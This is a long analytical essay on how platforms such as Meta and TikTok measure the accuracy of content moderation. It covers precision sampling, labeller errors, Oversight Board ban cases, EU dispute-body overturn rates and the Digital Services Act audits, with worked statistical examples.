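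The sample size matters most when somebody compares two reports. If each report used a sample of 1,000, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Facebook's move from "more than 90%" to "around 91%" could then be chance. Instagram's rise from just over 87% to 92% would be too large for chance alone, but it might still reflect a change in how people label the samples rather than an improvement in the removals.

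### When the labellers are wrong

The 95% range covers only sampling error. Meta acknowledges that its labellers sometimes make mistakes, and says these typically don't affect the measurement, though they could.

Suppose that Meta samples 1,000 removals, of which 910 were right and 90 wrong, so that the true precision is 91%. Its labellers err 5% of the time in each direction. On average they will label 45.5 of the right removals as wrong and 4.5 of the wrong ones as right. They end up counting 869 correct removals, and the measured precision is about 87%. In general, if e is the labellers' error rate,

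measured precision = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Scattered errors like these make a good system look worse than it is, because labellers see many more correct removals than incorrect ones and so have more chances to mislabel them. If labellers with this error rate had produced Meta's 91%, the true figure would be nearly 96%.

A tiebreaker helps a lot if the labellers make their mistakes independently. If each of them errs 5% of the time, at least two out of three will be wrong about the same item only 0.7% of the time, and a true 91% is measured as 90.4%. But labellers who work from the same guidance don't make mistakes independently. If the guidance misleads them about a slang word, the first two will agree on the wrong answer and nobody will call in the third.

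Now suppose that an AI model labels the sample. It makes no new mistakes but repeats two-thirds of the classifier's, perhaps because both models learned from similar data and misread the same jokes. It approves 60 of the 90 wrongful removals, so it counts 970 removals as correct, and the measured precision is 97%.

| Who labels 1,000 removals, 910 of them right | Right removals labelled right | Wrong removals labelled right | Measured precision |
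|---|---|---|---|
| People who never err | 910 | 0 | 91% |
| People who err 5% of the time | 864.5 | 4.5 | 86.9% |
| The majority of three such people, erring independently | 903.4 | 0.7 | 90.4% |
| An AI model that repeats two-thirds of the classifier's mistakes | 910 | 60 | 97% |

Mistakes that the labeller and the classifier share are the more dangerous kind because they make the classifier look more accurate than it is. The usual 95% range would run from about 95.9% to 98.1% and miss the truth by almost five points. A larger sample would only narrow the range around the wrong number. The result wouldn't look odd to anyone at the company, since the labeller would also nearly always agree with a good classifier.

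Meta has not said that AI labels its precision samples, and its description of the method mentions only people. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, said that AI tools were helping to measure prevalence, which is how much forbidden content remains on its platforms, and that the next reports would reflect this. The same problem could arise there. If the AI system that removes posts and the one that labels the sample both overlook a forbidden post, it stays up and isn't counted.

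If 10 of every 10,000 sampled items break the rules on nudity and the labelling system misses three of them, reported prevalence drops from 0.10% to 0.07%, although nothing on the platform has changed. Meta's next report included a fall of about this size. Prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook went from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited language models that had closed gaps in enforcement, which is plausible because a system that catches more nudity leaves less of it up. There is no evidence that AI labelling contributed to the fall, but an outsider could not distinguish the two causes from the published numbers. Meta could distinguish them by having people label part of the same sample and comparing the results.

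Changes in labelling have moved Meta's prevalence figures before. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta said it only "appeared to increase" because the company had improved its reviewers' training and working methods. If so, reviewers were finding about 50% more nudity than before, and the earlier figures were far too low. For rare content, then, reviewers' mistakes can matter far more than sampling error.

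### What an average can hide

Precision leaves out the forbidden posts that Meta missed. It also, by Meta's description, measures the company's "systems and reviewers" together, so the rise to 91% and 92% does not show that language models are more accurate than the people they replaced.

A global average can also hide much worse results for some users. If four-fifths of removals are in languages where precision is 94%, and the remaining fifth are in languages where it is 79%, the average is still 91%. In the second group of languages, more than one in five removals would be mistakes. Meta samples posts in several languages to make the global figure representative, which is a different aim from measuring any one language well.

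Quarterly averages hide short failures in the same way. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period", though Meta did not say how long. Its rate of mistakes was otherwise steady. If 90% of a system's removals are normally correct, and wrongful removals double for one week out of thirteen, precision falls to about 82% that week but only to 89.3% for the quarter. A sample of 1,000 could not reliably detect the quarterly change. Even a brief rise in wrongful removals could matter, for example if it came just before an election.

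### Bans are not in the figure

Meta's precision figure covers removed content, not disabled accounts. An account's behaviour rather than a post had triggered the No Kings removals, so labelling a sample of removed posts would not have revealed the mistake. The Oversight Board (2026) said in an October statement that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught it. The Board also found it unclear why the accounts were not in cross-check, a programme through which Meta can ensure that a person reviews any decision against an important civic organisation. It said Meta often cites how many accounts it has removed but has no public measures of how well its enforcement works in elections.

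Board member Michael McConnell says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for good reason. Until 2026, the Board could review individual posts but not account bans.

The Oversight Board issued its first decision on an account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), on 4 June 2026. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers and then asked the Board to review the decision. Two of the account's posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. The Board considered these credible threats to shoot her and upheld the ban, but it had serious concerns about due process, both for the journalist and for people who lose their accounts.

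The threats had stayed up until the journalist complained to people she knew at Meta. Employees passed her complaints to internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed a post that directed a sexual insult at her. It identified the bullseye posts as threats only the second time. This was a very serious false negative, and no precision estimate would have found it. The episode also shows that Meta's internal teams can get an escalated case wrong the first time, which matters because Meta tests its AI against its own best reviewers.

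The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had banned them or who thought the reason was wrong, and many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Users also complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, apparently without a person looking at them. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against bans. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless some of these appeals never reached the final stage. The Board called many of the experiences anecdotal, and users cannot see who or what rejected their appeals.

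The Board said that an appeal does not work if the company puts the same decision through the same automated process and expects a different result. Such an appeal is like a labeller that repeats all the classifier's mistakes. It would overturn no decisions, and anyone who used the overturn rate to judge accuracy would conclude that the company never bans people by mistake.

The Board wants companies to let users explain in writing why a ban was wrong, give human review priority in borderline cases and tell users what part automation played. It also wants regular figures, broken down by region and language, on how many accounts a company disables, under which rules, and how many after a request from a government or law enforcement agency. It does not ask for an error rate, so a company could publish all of this without revealing what share of its bans were mistakes. Meta could estimate that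 share with the method it already uses for posts, but its labellers would need to see much more than a single post. In a case like No Kings, they would also need to see the account's behaviour.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations. Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised an initial response after a review, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*.

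The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a second case on 2 December. It concerns an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. Meta referred both cases to the Board. Its internal experts decided on the ban in the first case, and a human reviewer judged the profile picture in the second. The Board has therefore not yet ruled on the kind of ban that most worried the commenters, in which software bans someone who says they did nothing wrong.

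### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

On 25 November 2026 The Guardian published warnings from several anonymous Meta employees, which Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* describes in detail. The employees said that some moderation teams had lost half or even two-thirds of their staff. One had tried several times to raise a problem with a team and found that the team no longer existed. They said that the AI systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often remove content that should stay. They also said that it had become much harder to find a person at Meta who could correct a mistake, even for users who know someone there.

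Meta answered that, on average, its AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people in its tests and caught 10% more real violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the published accounts do not explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

Together, the two figures are good evidence for Meta's side. Any classifier can catch more violations by flagging more posts, but this normally produces more false positives. A system that catches more violations with fewer false positives is better at telling forbidden posts from acceptable ones, at least for the posts in the test.

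The improvement is modest, though. Suppose "mistakes" means wrongful removals, and human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. On the same material, a model with Meta's averages would make 990 correct removals and 87 wrong ones. About 92% of its removals would be correct, compared with 90% for the human reviewers. About one in twelve would still be wrong, and there would be fewer staff to hear complaints.

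Much of what the employees said could be true even if Meta's figures are exactly right. They stressed that software works faster than people, so its mistakes can reach more users. A system that errs 13% less often but handles twice as many posts will make 74% more mistakes. Its mistakes are also likely to be clustered. A hundred reviewers who misunderstand a slogan will probably do so in different ways and on different days, while a single model may misclassify every post that contains it within the hour. One employee described the effect as mass takedowns. An average error rate doesn't show this clustering, because it counts a hundred mistakes about one protest the same as a hundred scattered ones.

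Meta and its employees disagree more directly about languages. Meta says that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, where the old ones covered about 80 languages, and that they handle regional slang and code words better. But a system can cover a language and still perform poorly in it. A single average from unnamed languages is not enough to confirm or refute the employees' complaint.

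The available outside numbers are inconclusive. According to The Guardian, Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that the 657 incidents were across all platforms, and that 514 of them were on Meta's. Even 514 is more than double the total for all of 2025. But the group can record only the incidents it hears about, so the count may have risen because the group became better known. The incidents it lists are also not necessarily mistakes or decisions made by AI. Meta says, for example, that most of its account removals in Brazil were to comply with court orders or election rules.

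The employees described the systems as a mix of language models and older algorithms, with thousands of constantly changing factors, that is opaque even to people who work at Meta. They could not rule out that political considerations had shaped the design, and one said that AI gives the company "plausible deniability". Meta called any suggestion of political bias unfounded. Outsiders can't judge that dispute without access to the systems' design.

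The dispute over accuracy is easier to resolve. According to heise, the Financial Times had already reported in June on internal complaints that Meta lacked adequate measures of its language models' performance. Meta rejected those complaints. The company already pays people to label samples of removed posts in many languages. If it also recorded whether a person or a model made each removal, and published the precision of human and model removals in each language, others could check both the employees' complaint about languages and Meta's 13% figure.

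## Appeals Centre Europe reviews disputed decisions

Nobody outside Meta can draw a random sample of its removals, but anyone in the European Union can ask an independent body to review a single decision. From April 2025 to March 2026, one such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, disagreed with 55% of the Facebook removals for which its reviewers saw the post (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Meta estimates that about 9% of Facebook removals are wrong. Both figures could be correct, because the Centre reviews disputed decisions rather than a random sample.

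### A right to outside review

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms handle content, gives people a right to outside review. Users may dispute a platform's decision to remove or hide their posts, suspend their accounts or stop their earnings, and people who reported a post may dispute the decision to leave it up (Council of the EU, 2022). They can choose any dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Both sides must engage with it in good faith, but its decisions do not bind them.

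Appeals Centre Europe is free for users and charges the platform a fee for each dispute it decides. Its start-up money came from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). Critics could suspect it of favouring Meta because of that funding, or of favouring users because a reputation for siding with them might attract more paid disputes. The Act tries to limit the second risk by forbidding pay that depends on the outcome.

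When a dispute is within its scope, the Centre asks the platform for the content or, if an account was suspended, for the last item that supposedly broke the rules. Its reviewers then decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including their exceptions, read with human rights in mind. They do not decide whether a post is illegal. Because of this limit, HateAid, a German organisation that advises people facing online abuse, sent the Centre only two cases, according to its *Rights without reach* (2025). Most moderation still falls within the Centre's standard, because platforms took 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Centre also excludes some policies entirely, including those on copyright, hacked accounts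 and child sexual abuse material.

### Judging a decision without knowing its cause

In March 2025 a user in Poland disputed Facebook's removal of a picture of someone checking himself for testicular cancer. The reviewers found that a medical exception covered the picture, as with the cancer infographics that Meta restored, and recommended putting it back with a warning screen. Again, they could decide from the post and the policy alone, without knowing what caused the mistake.

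For the same reason, the Centre's figures do not measure classifiers separately from people. The Act requires platforms to tell users whether automation played a part in a restriction or in handling a report of illegal content. HateAid doubts that they always do. TikTok and X handled its reports at such uniform speeds that it suspected large-scale automation, but neither labelled the decisions as automated. In Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*, Thomas Hughes, the Centre's chief executive, attributes many mistakes to weak attention to context, too little language expertise and users who disguise slurs with symbols. These explanations are plausible inferences from the posts, but the Centre cannot test them inside a platform's systems.

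Some overturned decisions are also less clearly mistakes than the one about the cancer picture. A user in France wanted Facebook to remove a post claiming that people who do not identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. Meta found no violation, but the Centre overturned that decision, relying on the stated aims of Meta's hate speech policy and the company's general principles of "Voice, Dignity and Safety". A careful moderator who followed the detailed rules might have sided with Meta. Both cases count equally toward the overturn rate, so the rate includes some disagreement about what a policy means.

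### Seven thousand wins by default

The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes in the year, about half of them within its scope, and made 10,285 decisions. It may decide in the user's favour by default if a platform does not send the content within 30 days, and it did so 7,378 times.

| What the user disputed | Decisions | Reviewers saw the content | Overturned, of those seen | Default decisions |
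|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | nearly 1,800 | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| A reported post left up | over 3,200 | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Suspension of an account | about 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| All | 10,285 | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

(The totals for suspensions are what remains after subtracting the other two rows, so they are approximate and include a few disputes about pages and groups.)

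Reviewers can assess a decision without the model's reason, but they need to see the post. Once a platform has removed a picture, they have only the policy and the user's description, which are not enough to tell whether the picture met an exception. If the platform left the post up, reviewers can open it through the link the user supplied. They therefore saw about two-thirds of the posts left up, but only one-third of the removed posts.

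Account suspensions are the hardest decisions to review. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram bans, and Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100. Sometimes platforms sent only the short biography from the user's profile. In one case TikTok supplied a post that praised throwing a brick into somebody's apartment, and the reviewers upheld the ban. But one post might not be enough to judge a ban that rests on a long series of posts or on an account's behaviour, as with the No Kings accounts. The last post could be harmless and the ban still correct, or the other way round.

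Overturn rates that include default decisions overstate how often the Centre found a platform wrong, because a default decision is not such a finding. In its first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025, the Centre announced that it had overturned more than three-quarters of platforms' decisions. About two-thirds of those overturned decisions were defaults, and the rate among decisions made on content was 52%. The second report's main figure, 59%, covers only decisions made on content. It would have been 88% if it had included defaults, as the first report's figure did.

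### How 9% can become 55%

Suppose Facebook removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, so its precision is 90%. Of the 100 wronged users, 11 reach review, as do 9 of the 900 users whose posts broke the rules. The reviewers see 20 posts and correctly overturn 11 decisions, or 55%. This is higher than the 10% error rate because wronged users are 11 times as likely as the others to reach review (11% against 1%).

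In general, if w is the share of removals that are wrong and k is how many times likelier a wronged user is to reach review,

overturn rate = k·w / (k·w + 1 − w)

The Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed and 47% of the Instagram ones. Those rates fit Meta's precision estimates of 91% and 92% only if mistaken removals were about 12 times as likely as correct ones to reach the Centre from Facebook, and about 10 times as likely from Instagram.

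Nobody has measured k. A large value is believable, because a person who knowingly posted pornography has little reason to find a dispute body and fill in a form. But the same overturn rate would fit very different levels of precision:

| True precision of removals | k needed for an overturn rate of 55% |
|---|---|
| 99% | 121 |
| 91% | 12 |
| 70% | 3 |
| 45% | 1 |

The Centre's 55% overturn rate therefore neither supports nor refutes Meta's estimate. Calculating an error rate from it would require knowing how often users dispute correct decisions and how often they dispute incorrect ones. Someone could find this out, for example, by reviewing a random sample of removals and checking which of the affected users had filed a dispute.

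If Facebook first corrected 50 of the 100 wrongful removals on internal appeal, the remaining 50 would have to be about 22 times as likely as the correct removals to reach the Centre. But selection may not explain the whole gap. The Centre's reviewers may read a policy more generously than Meta's labellers do, and Meta's precision figure is worldwide, while the Centre handles only disputes from the EU.

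Platforms make a second selection when they send some posts and not others. The Centre would have overturned about 17% of the disputed removals if every removal it could not see was correct, and about 84% if every one was wrong. A platform could lower its overturn rate by withholding its most embarrassing mistakes. There is no evidence that any platform does this, and the missing posts may be ones that are hard for its systems to trace. Either way, the range is too wide to be confident that the 52% figure holds even for all disputed removals.

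The problem is severe for suspensions. Reviewers saw content in fewer than 3% of the eligible cases, so the 35% figure is nearly useless as an estimate and does not show that platforms are more careful with bans than with single posts.

This second selection affects posts left up less because of the links. If the reviewers had seen everything, between 41% and 75% of those decisions would have gone against the platform. But the first selection is probably much stronger for these posts. Three campaign groups, digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium, look for hateful posts and submit the ones they believe break the rules. They supplied more than 1,000 of the posts that reviewers saw, and the Centre overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions on them. Reported hate speech that platforms left up makes up nearly half of everything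 the reviewers saw, so the overall rate of 59% depends heavily on what campaigners chose to send.

The Centre found that TikTok had been wrong in 83% of 291 disputes about potential hate speech, all of which concerned posts that TikTok had left up. A BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished misstated this as "83% of potential hate speech was not taken down", but the Centre's count excluded any hate speech that TikTok had removed. YouTube's lower rate of 58% doesn't show that YouTube is better at finding hate speech, because different people may have complained about different kinds of post.

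The individual decisions are better evidence than the rates. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the organisation Vigilia Tech disputed Meta's decisions on hundreds of racist Instagram posts. Many compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's policy explicitly forbids. By the time the Centre published its report, it had reviewed 20 of the posts and overturned Meta's decision on all of them. These cases don't measure Instagram's recall, because it may have caught thousands of similar comments. But 20 clear failures of the same kind, all after users had reported the posts, show that something in Instagram's handling of reports needed fixing.

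### Another dispute body, and the platforms' own appeals

User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, received 8,749 cases in 2025. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded, and in 72.1% of those in which it reviewed the substance. The writers work for either User Rights or Tremau, a company that sells moderation software, so all have an interest in the system's success.

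User Rights' 72.1% is higher than the Appeals Centre's 59%, which is a little surprising because User Rights first shows the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. The platform reversed its decision in 35.8% of completed cases, which ought to remove many of the obvious mistakes before review. But User Rights also covers LinkedIn and may judge whether content is illegal, and its users may bring different complaints, so the comparison does not show that it is the stricter reviewer. User Rights also often lacks evidence, much like the Appeals Centre with removed posts. Where it expected a platform to supply restricted content, it had to make 66% of its decisions without the necessary information.

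Far more people complain to the platform itself. The Act requires platforms to offer free internal appeals and forbids them to decide these by automated means alone. According to the European Commission, users contested 165 million decisions through these appeals in the Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA appeals*, Kieran Maynard's analysis of the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, found that platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with known outcomes. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose any of their outcomes.

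Assuming most reversals were justified, platforms made tens of millions of mistakes by their own account. The reversal rate is harder to interpret because it depends on who complains, as the dispute bodies' rates do, and on how willing a platform is to admit a mistake. A high rate could come from poor first decisions or from careful review of complaints.

In 2024 and 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts to five platforms after its lawyers had judged each one very likely illegal. In 2024 Facebook removed 65% of the posts HateAid reported there, and 37.5% of HateAid's complaints about the rest succeeded. In 2025 Facebook removed only 41%, and only 6% of the complaints succeeded. Facebook's first decisions had probably not improved, although the falling reversal rate alone might have suggested that they had. HateAid cautions that the results from its small, hand-picked sample are not representative.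 Meta had also relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025, but that did not change which posts were illegal.

An internal appeal also works badly if the second reviewer has no new information. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram do not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The appeals did not appear to let users add an explanation or evidence, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*. Meta denied breaking the law.

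### Why platforms withhold posts, and whether they obey

Privacy is the platforms' most serious objection. YouTube told a reporter in October 2025 that it would not hand over user data without an agreement that complied with EU privacy law, according to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals*. Releasing deleted posts to outsiders without safeguards could harm users. But YouTube has since signed such an agreement with the Centre and sent its first posts, so the objection was a reason to delay sharing rather than to refuse it permanently.

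Platforms also say that they cannot find the content. Eder and colleagues accept that some platforms have trouble tracing a decision through their own systems. The problem seems real but at least partly solvable. Meta lets users generate a reference number for a dispute, which often allows it to find the post automatically. TikTok had no such number in the period covered by the first report, when staff had to search by hand and the Centre took 118 days on average to decide a TikTok dispute.

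Other objections concern the law's scope. YouTube maintains that the Act does not cover comments. Some platforms argue that users cannot dispute a ban for repeatedly posting forbidden content. The Centre rejects this argument, and the Act supports the Centre's view because it expressly lets users dispute suspensions that a platform bases on what they posted. The Act is less clear about bans based purely on an account's behaviour.

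When the Centre overturns a decision, the platform may ignore the ruling. By the end of August 2025, the Centre had overturned roughly 1,000 of Meta's decisions, most of them by default. Meta had carried out around 100 of these rulings, about half of those it had answered and about a tenth of the total, though many of the default rulings were only weeks old. TikTok had answered in 20 cases and complied in 10.

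The second report gives no overall figure for how often platforms carry out the Centre's decisions, because platforms do not consistently tell the Centre what they did. The Centre knows that Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude, which Facebook had removed although the nipples were blurred as the policy requires. But among the 1,000-odd disputes from the three campaign groups, it knows of only a handful in which the platform carried out its decision. Several of the racist posts about the footballers also stayed on Instagram.

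User Rights keeps better records. By its main measure, content ends up as User Rights recommended in about 90% of TikTok cases and 13% of Meta cases. These figures include cases in which it agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. The share of complainants who got what they wanted was 69% for TikTok and below 7% for Meta.

Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that non-binding decisions still matter because they push platforms to reconsider and, taken together, reveal recurring failures. Decisions can do this for posts that reviewers can open through a link, but for bans, reviewers depend on platforms to send evidence. In June 2026, Hughes wrote that platforms, dispute bodies, national regulators and the Commission were discussing common standards to make sharing this evidence possible.

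## The yearly audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act

Appeals Centre Europe can review only the decisions that users dispute, and platforms often don't send it the post. An auditor working under the same law could randomly sample all of a platform's decisions. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have an independent auditor assess their compliance every year, and to give the auditor access to all relevant data. The audit covers Article 15, which requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Zornetta (2026) counts the audits among the Act's most significant innovations, because outsiders have long been unable to verify what platforms disclose.

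The Act requires platforms to publish an error rate and to give auditors enough access to check it. But in the first round of audits, in late 2024, most auditors declined to vouch for how the platforms' algorithms work.

### What "accuracy" leaves open

The largest platforms must report every six months and break their accuracy figures down by official EU language. Article 15 does not define accuracy or set a minimum for it, so a platform with a poor classifier can comply by reporting poor figures.

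Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) showed how misleading an accuracy figure can be in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. They ran a crude ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which human annotators had labelled toxic. The filter caught only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of what it removed was not toxic. Its literal accuracy, the share of all comments it classified correctly, was still nearly 95%. Removing nothing would have scored 94%, much as a classifier that flags nothing scored 99.9% in the earlier example with 100,000 posts.

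Wei and colleagues want regulators to specify the measure, the reference labels and the sample. They choose precision and recall as the measures and tie each to a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wrongful removals interfere with freedom of expression, so precision indicates how far a platform respects that freedom. Recall indicates how well the platform protects people from discrimination, which missed hate speech exposes them to. A platform can usually raise one measure, while lowering the other, by changing how confident the classifier must be before it removes a post. If the platform published both, outsiders could see what balance it had chosen.

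The reference labels could be based on either the law or the platform's own rules, since the Act covers content that either one forbids. The platform's rules are easier to use because the platform has already turned them into instructions for reviewers. Wei and colleagues warn that measuring recall for illegal content is feasible only if somebody can turn the legal definition into guidelines that a person without legal training can apply.

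The sample could come from everything visible on the platform during the reporting period, or only from posts that users have reported as illegal. Platforms have to examine reported posts, so mistakes there may matter more, but some reports are unfounded or malicious. Wei and colleagues would give platforms some freedom in choosing the sample. On Snapchat, for example, most content is not public, and it may make more sense to count views than posts.

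Recall costs much more to measure than precision, and Wei and colleagues calculate how much. Let p be the share of the posts left up that break the rules. To estimate p to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

n = 96 × (1 − p) / p

labels. That is 865 labels if 10% of the posts break the rules, about 9,500 if 1% do, and about 96,000 if 0.1% do.

Stratified sampling can reduce the amount of labelling. A second classifier scores every visible post for how likely it is to break the rules, and the platform sorts the posts into bins by score. Reviewers label a random sample from each bin. The overall estimate is the average of the bins' results, weighted by how many posts each bin holds. Reviewers can spend less time on bins where almost everything is harmless. A bad second classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because reviewers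 supply all the labels. Their mistakes still affect the estimate, as they do Meta's precision figure. On the news comments, the best version of the method reduced labelling by up to half.

Wei and colleagues also tried the method on six Reddit communities, labelling 400 visible comments from each to estimate how many personal attacks had stayed up. They estimated that moderation had caught at most about 10% of the attacks in a politics community and 84% in one for legal advice. These are upper limits because the researchers could not see the removed comments and assumed that all of them were personal attacks.

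The margins of error in the Reddit study look too small. In the politics community, 7% of the labelled comments were attacks, and the published range is 6.4% to 7.6%. With 400 labels, the range should be roughly 5% to 9%. The difference between the two communities would remain after this correction, but a regulator who relied on the published ranges would ask platforms for too few labels.

### The Commission's template

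Wei and colleagues noted that an early draft of the European Commission's reporting template required only an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final version, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), is better because it requires more detail. Since July 2025, platforms have had to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system, such as a classifier, and describe how they calculated the figures.

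In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy calls the information that platforms had published under this part of Article 15 "essentially meaningless" and writes that the template did not address the definitions of the metrics. That is only half right, because the instructions for these fields do name precision and recall, but they let the platform choose the labels and the sample.

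They also ask for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Removed posts include none of the violating posts that the system missed, so recall among them is always 100%, and accuracy equals precision. A platform that took the wording literally could therefore report perfect recall, though a conscientious one will use a wider sample.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says that the common format will allow consistency checks at scale. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) ran such checks on eight platforms' first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. They compared the reports with 630 million records of individual decisions that the platforms had sent to a public EU database. All eight had problems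 with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. X sent almost no records for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the half-year was 31 days.

Outsiders can find mistakes like these by comparing published numbers, but they cannot check an error rate this way because the database records do not contain the posts and cannot be matched to specific posts.

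### TikTok's 97.6%

TikTok reported 97.6% precision for its automated decisions in the second half of 2025. In the sentence Social Media Today quotes, TikTok describes this as the share of decisions "being confirmed as correct" but doesn't say who confirmed them or how.

TikTok's earlier reports were more explicit. Its *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* treats the outcomes of users' appeals as the relevant measure for automated removals. Its *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* defines accuracy as the share of videos and ads for which the original decision was "upheld or maintained", and reports it as 98.6%.

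Under that definition, a wrongful removal probably counts as correct unless the user appeals and wins. In those three months, TikTok received about 1.6 million appeals from people who had posted content, and it reversed about 945,000 decisions. A rate based only on appealed decisions would almost certainly have been far below 98.6%, so the calculation must have included decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose 10% of automated decisions are wrong and 14% of the wronged users appeal, all successfully. TikTok would overturn 1.4% of its decisions and report 98.6% accuracy, although the true figure would be 90%.

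The result also depends on which decisions TikTok counts. In the same three months it removed about 13 million videos and ads and restricted another 61 million items, for example by keeping them out of its recommended feed. The 945,000 reversals equal 7.3% of removals, but 1.3% of removals and restrictions combined. TikTok warns against comparing these numbers directly because some appeals concern decisions from an earlier period. The totals also include decisions by people, so neither percentage is the error rate of TikTok's software. The 98.6% figure includes restrictions, which makes the software look more accurate if users seldom contest them.

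TikTok also reported error rates by country, from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. Its software may have made mistakes seven times as often in Greece as in Slovakia, or Greek users may have appealed more often.

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, but it is unclear whether the later 97.6% figure uses the same method. If it does, the error rate tripled in half a year, from 0.8% to 2.4%. The figures may measure different things, because the new template took effect between the two reports and TikTok now calls its figure "precision" instead of "accuracy". If TikTok switched from counting appeals to labelling a random sample, the lower figure would reflect better measurement rather than worse moderation.

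Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. At a precision of 97.6%, about 2.3 million of those automated removals would have been wrong.

An auditor could check the overall figure by having people label about 900 randomly chosen automated removals, which is enough to estimate a precision near 97.6% to within one percentage point. Doing the same for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 21,600 labels.

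### What the auditors vouched for

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reviews most of the reports from the first round, which covered 19 services. Large accounting firms wrote most of the reports. Ernst & Young (EY) audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired FTI Consulting instead.

EY warned in its report on YouTube that algorithms may not always work as intended or precisely enough, and may repeat their programmers' biases. For that reason, EY wrote, "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" about the algorithms' "design, operation, and monitoring". EY's other reports contain similar statements, as do KPMG's on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn.

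Holznagel reads this as giving up on any real audit of algorithms. A milder reading is possible, because EY also wrote that it had examined the algorithms as far as it needed to judge compliance. Even on that reading, accuracy figures could go unchecked, because Article 15 requires a platform to publish accuracy indicators but doesn't require its classifier to be accurate. Without labelling any videos, an auditor could confirm that YouTube had published a number and described a method.

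EY also left Meta to interpret the law. Their contract ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. EY tested compliance against criteria that copied the Act's wording and added Meta's definitions where Meta had any. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of those definitions inadequate.

The approach did make Meta's definitions public. For instance, Facebook treats a decision on a user's complaint as "timely" if it comes within 72 hours. But if an auditor handled Article 15 this way, the platform could define "accuracy" itself, and the auditor would only check that the platform had followed its own definition.

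The audit reports describe little testing. Platforms must confirm receipt when somebody reports illegal content. In its account of testing this on Facebook, EY mentions inspecting one submission. If a system fails one time in ten, a single test misses the fault 90% of the time, while 30 tests miss it about 4% of the time. Holznagel points out that under an earlier German law, testers sent platforms a substantial number of content reports and watched what happened.

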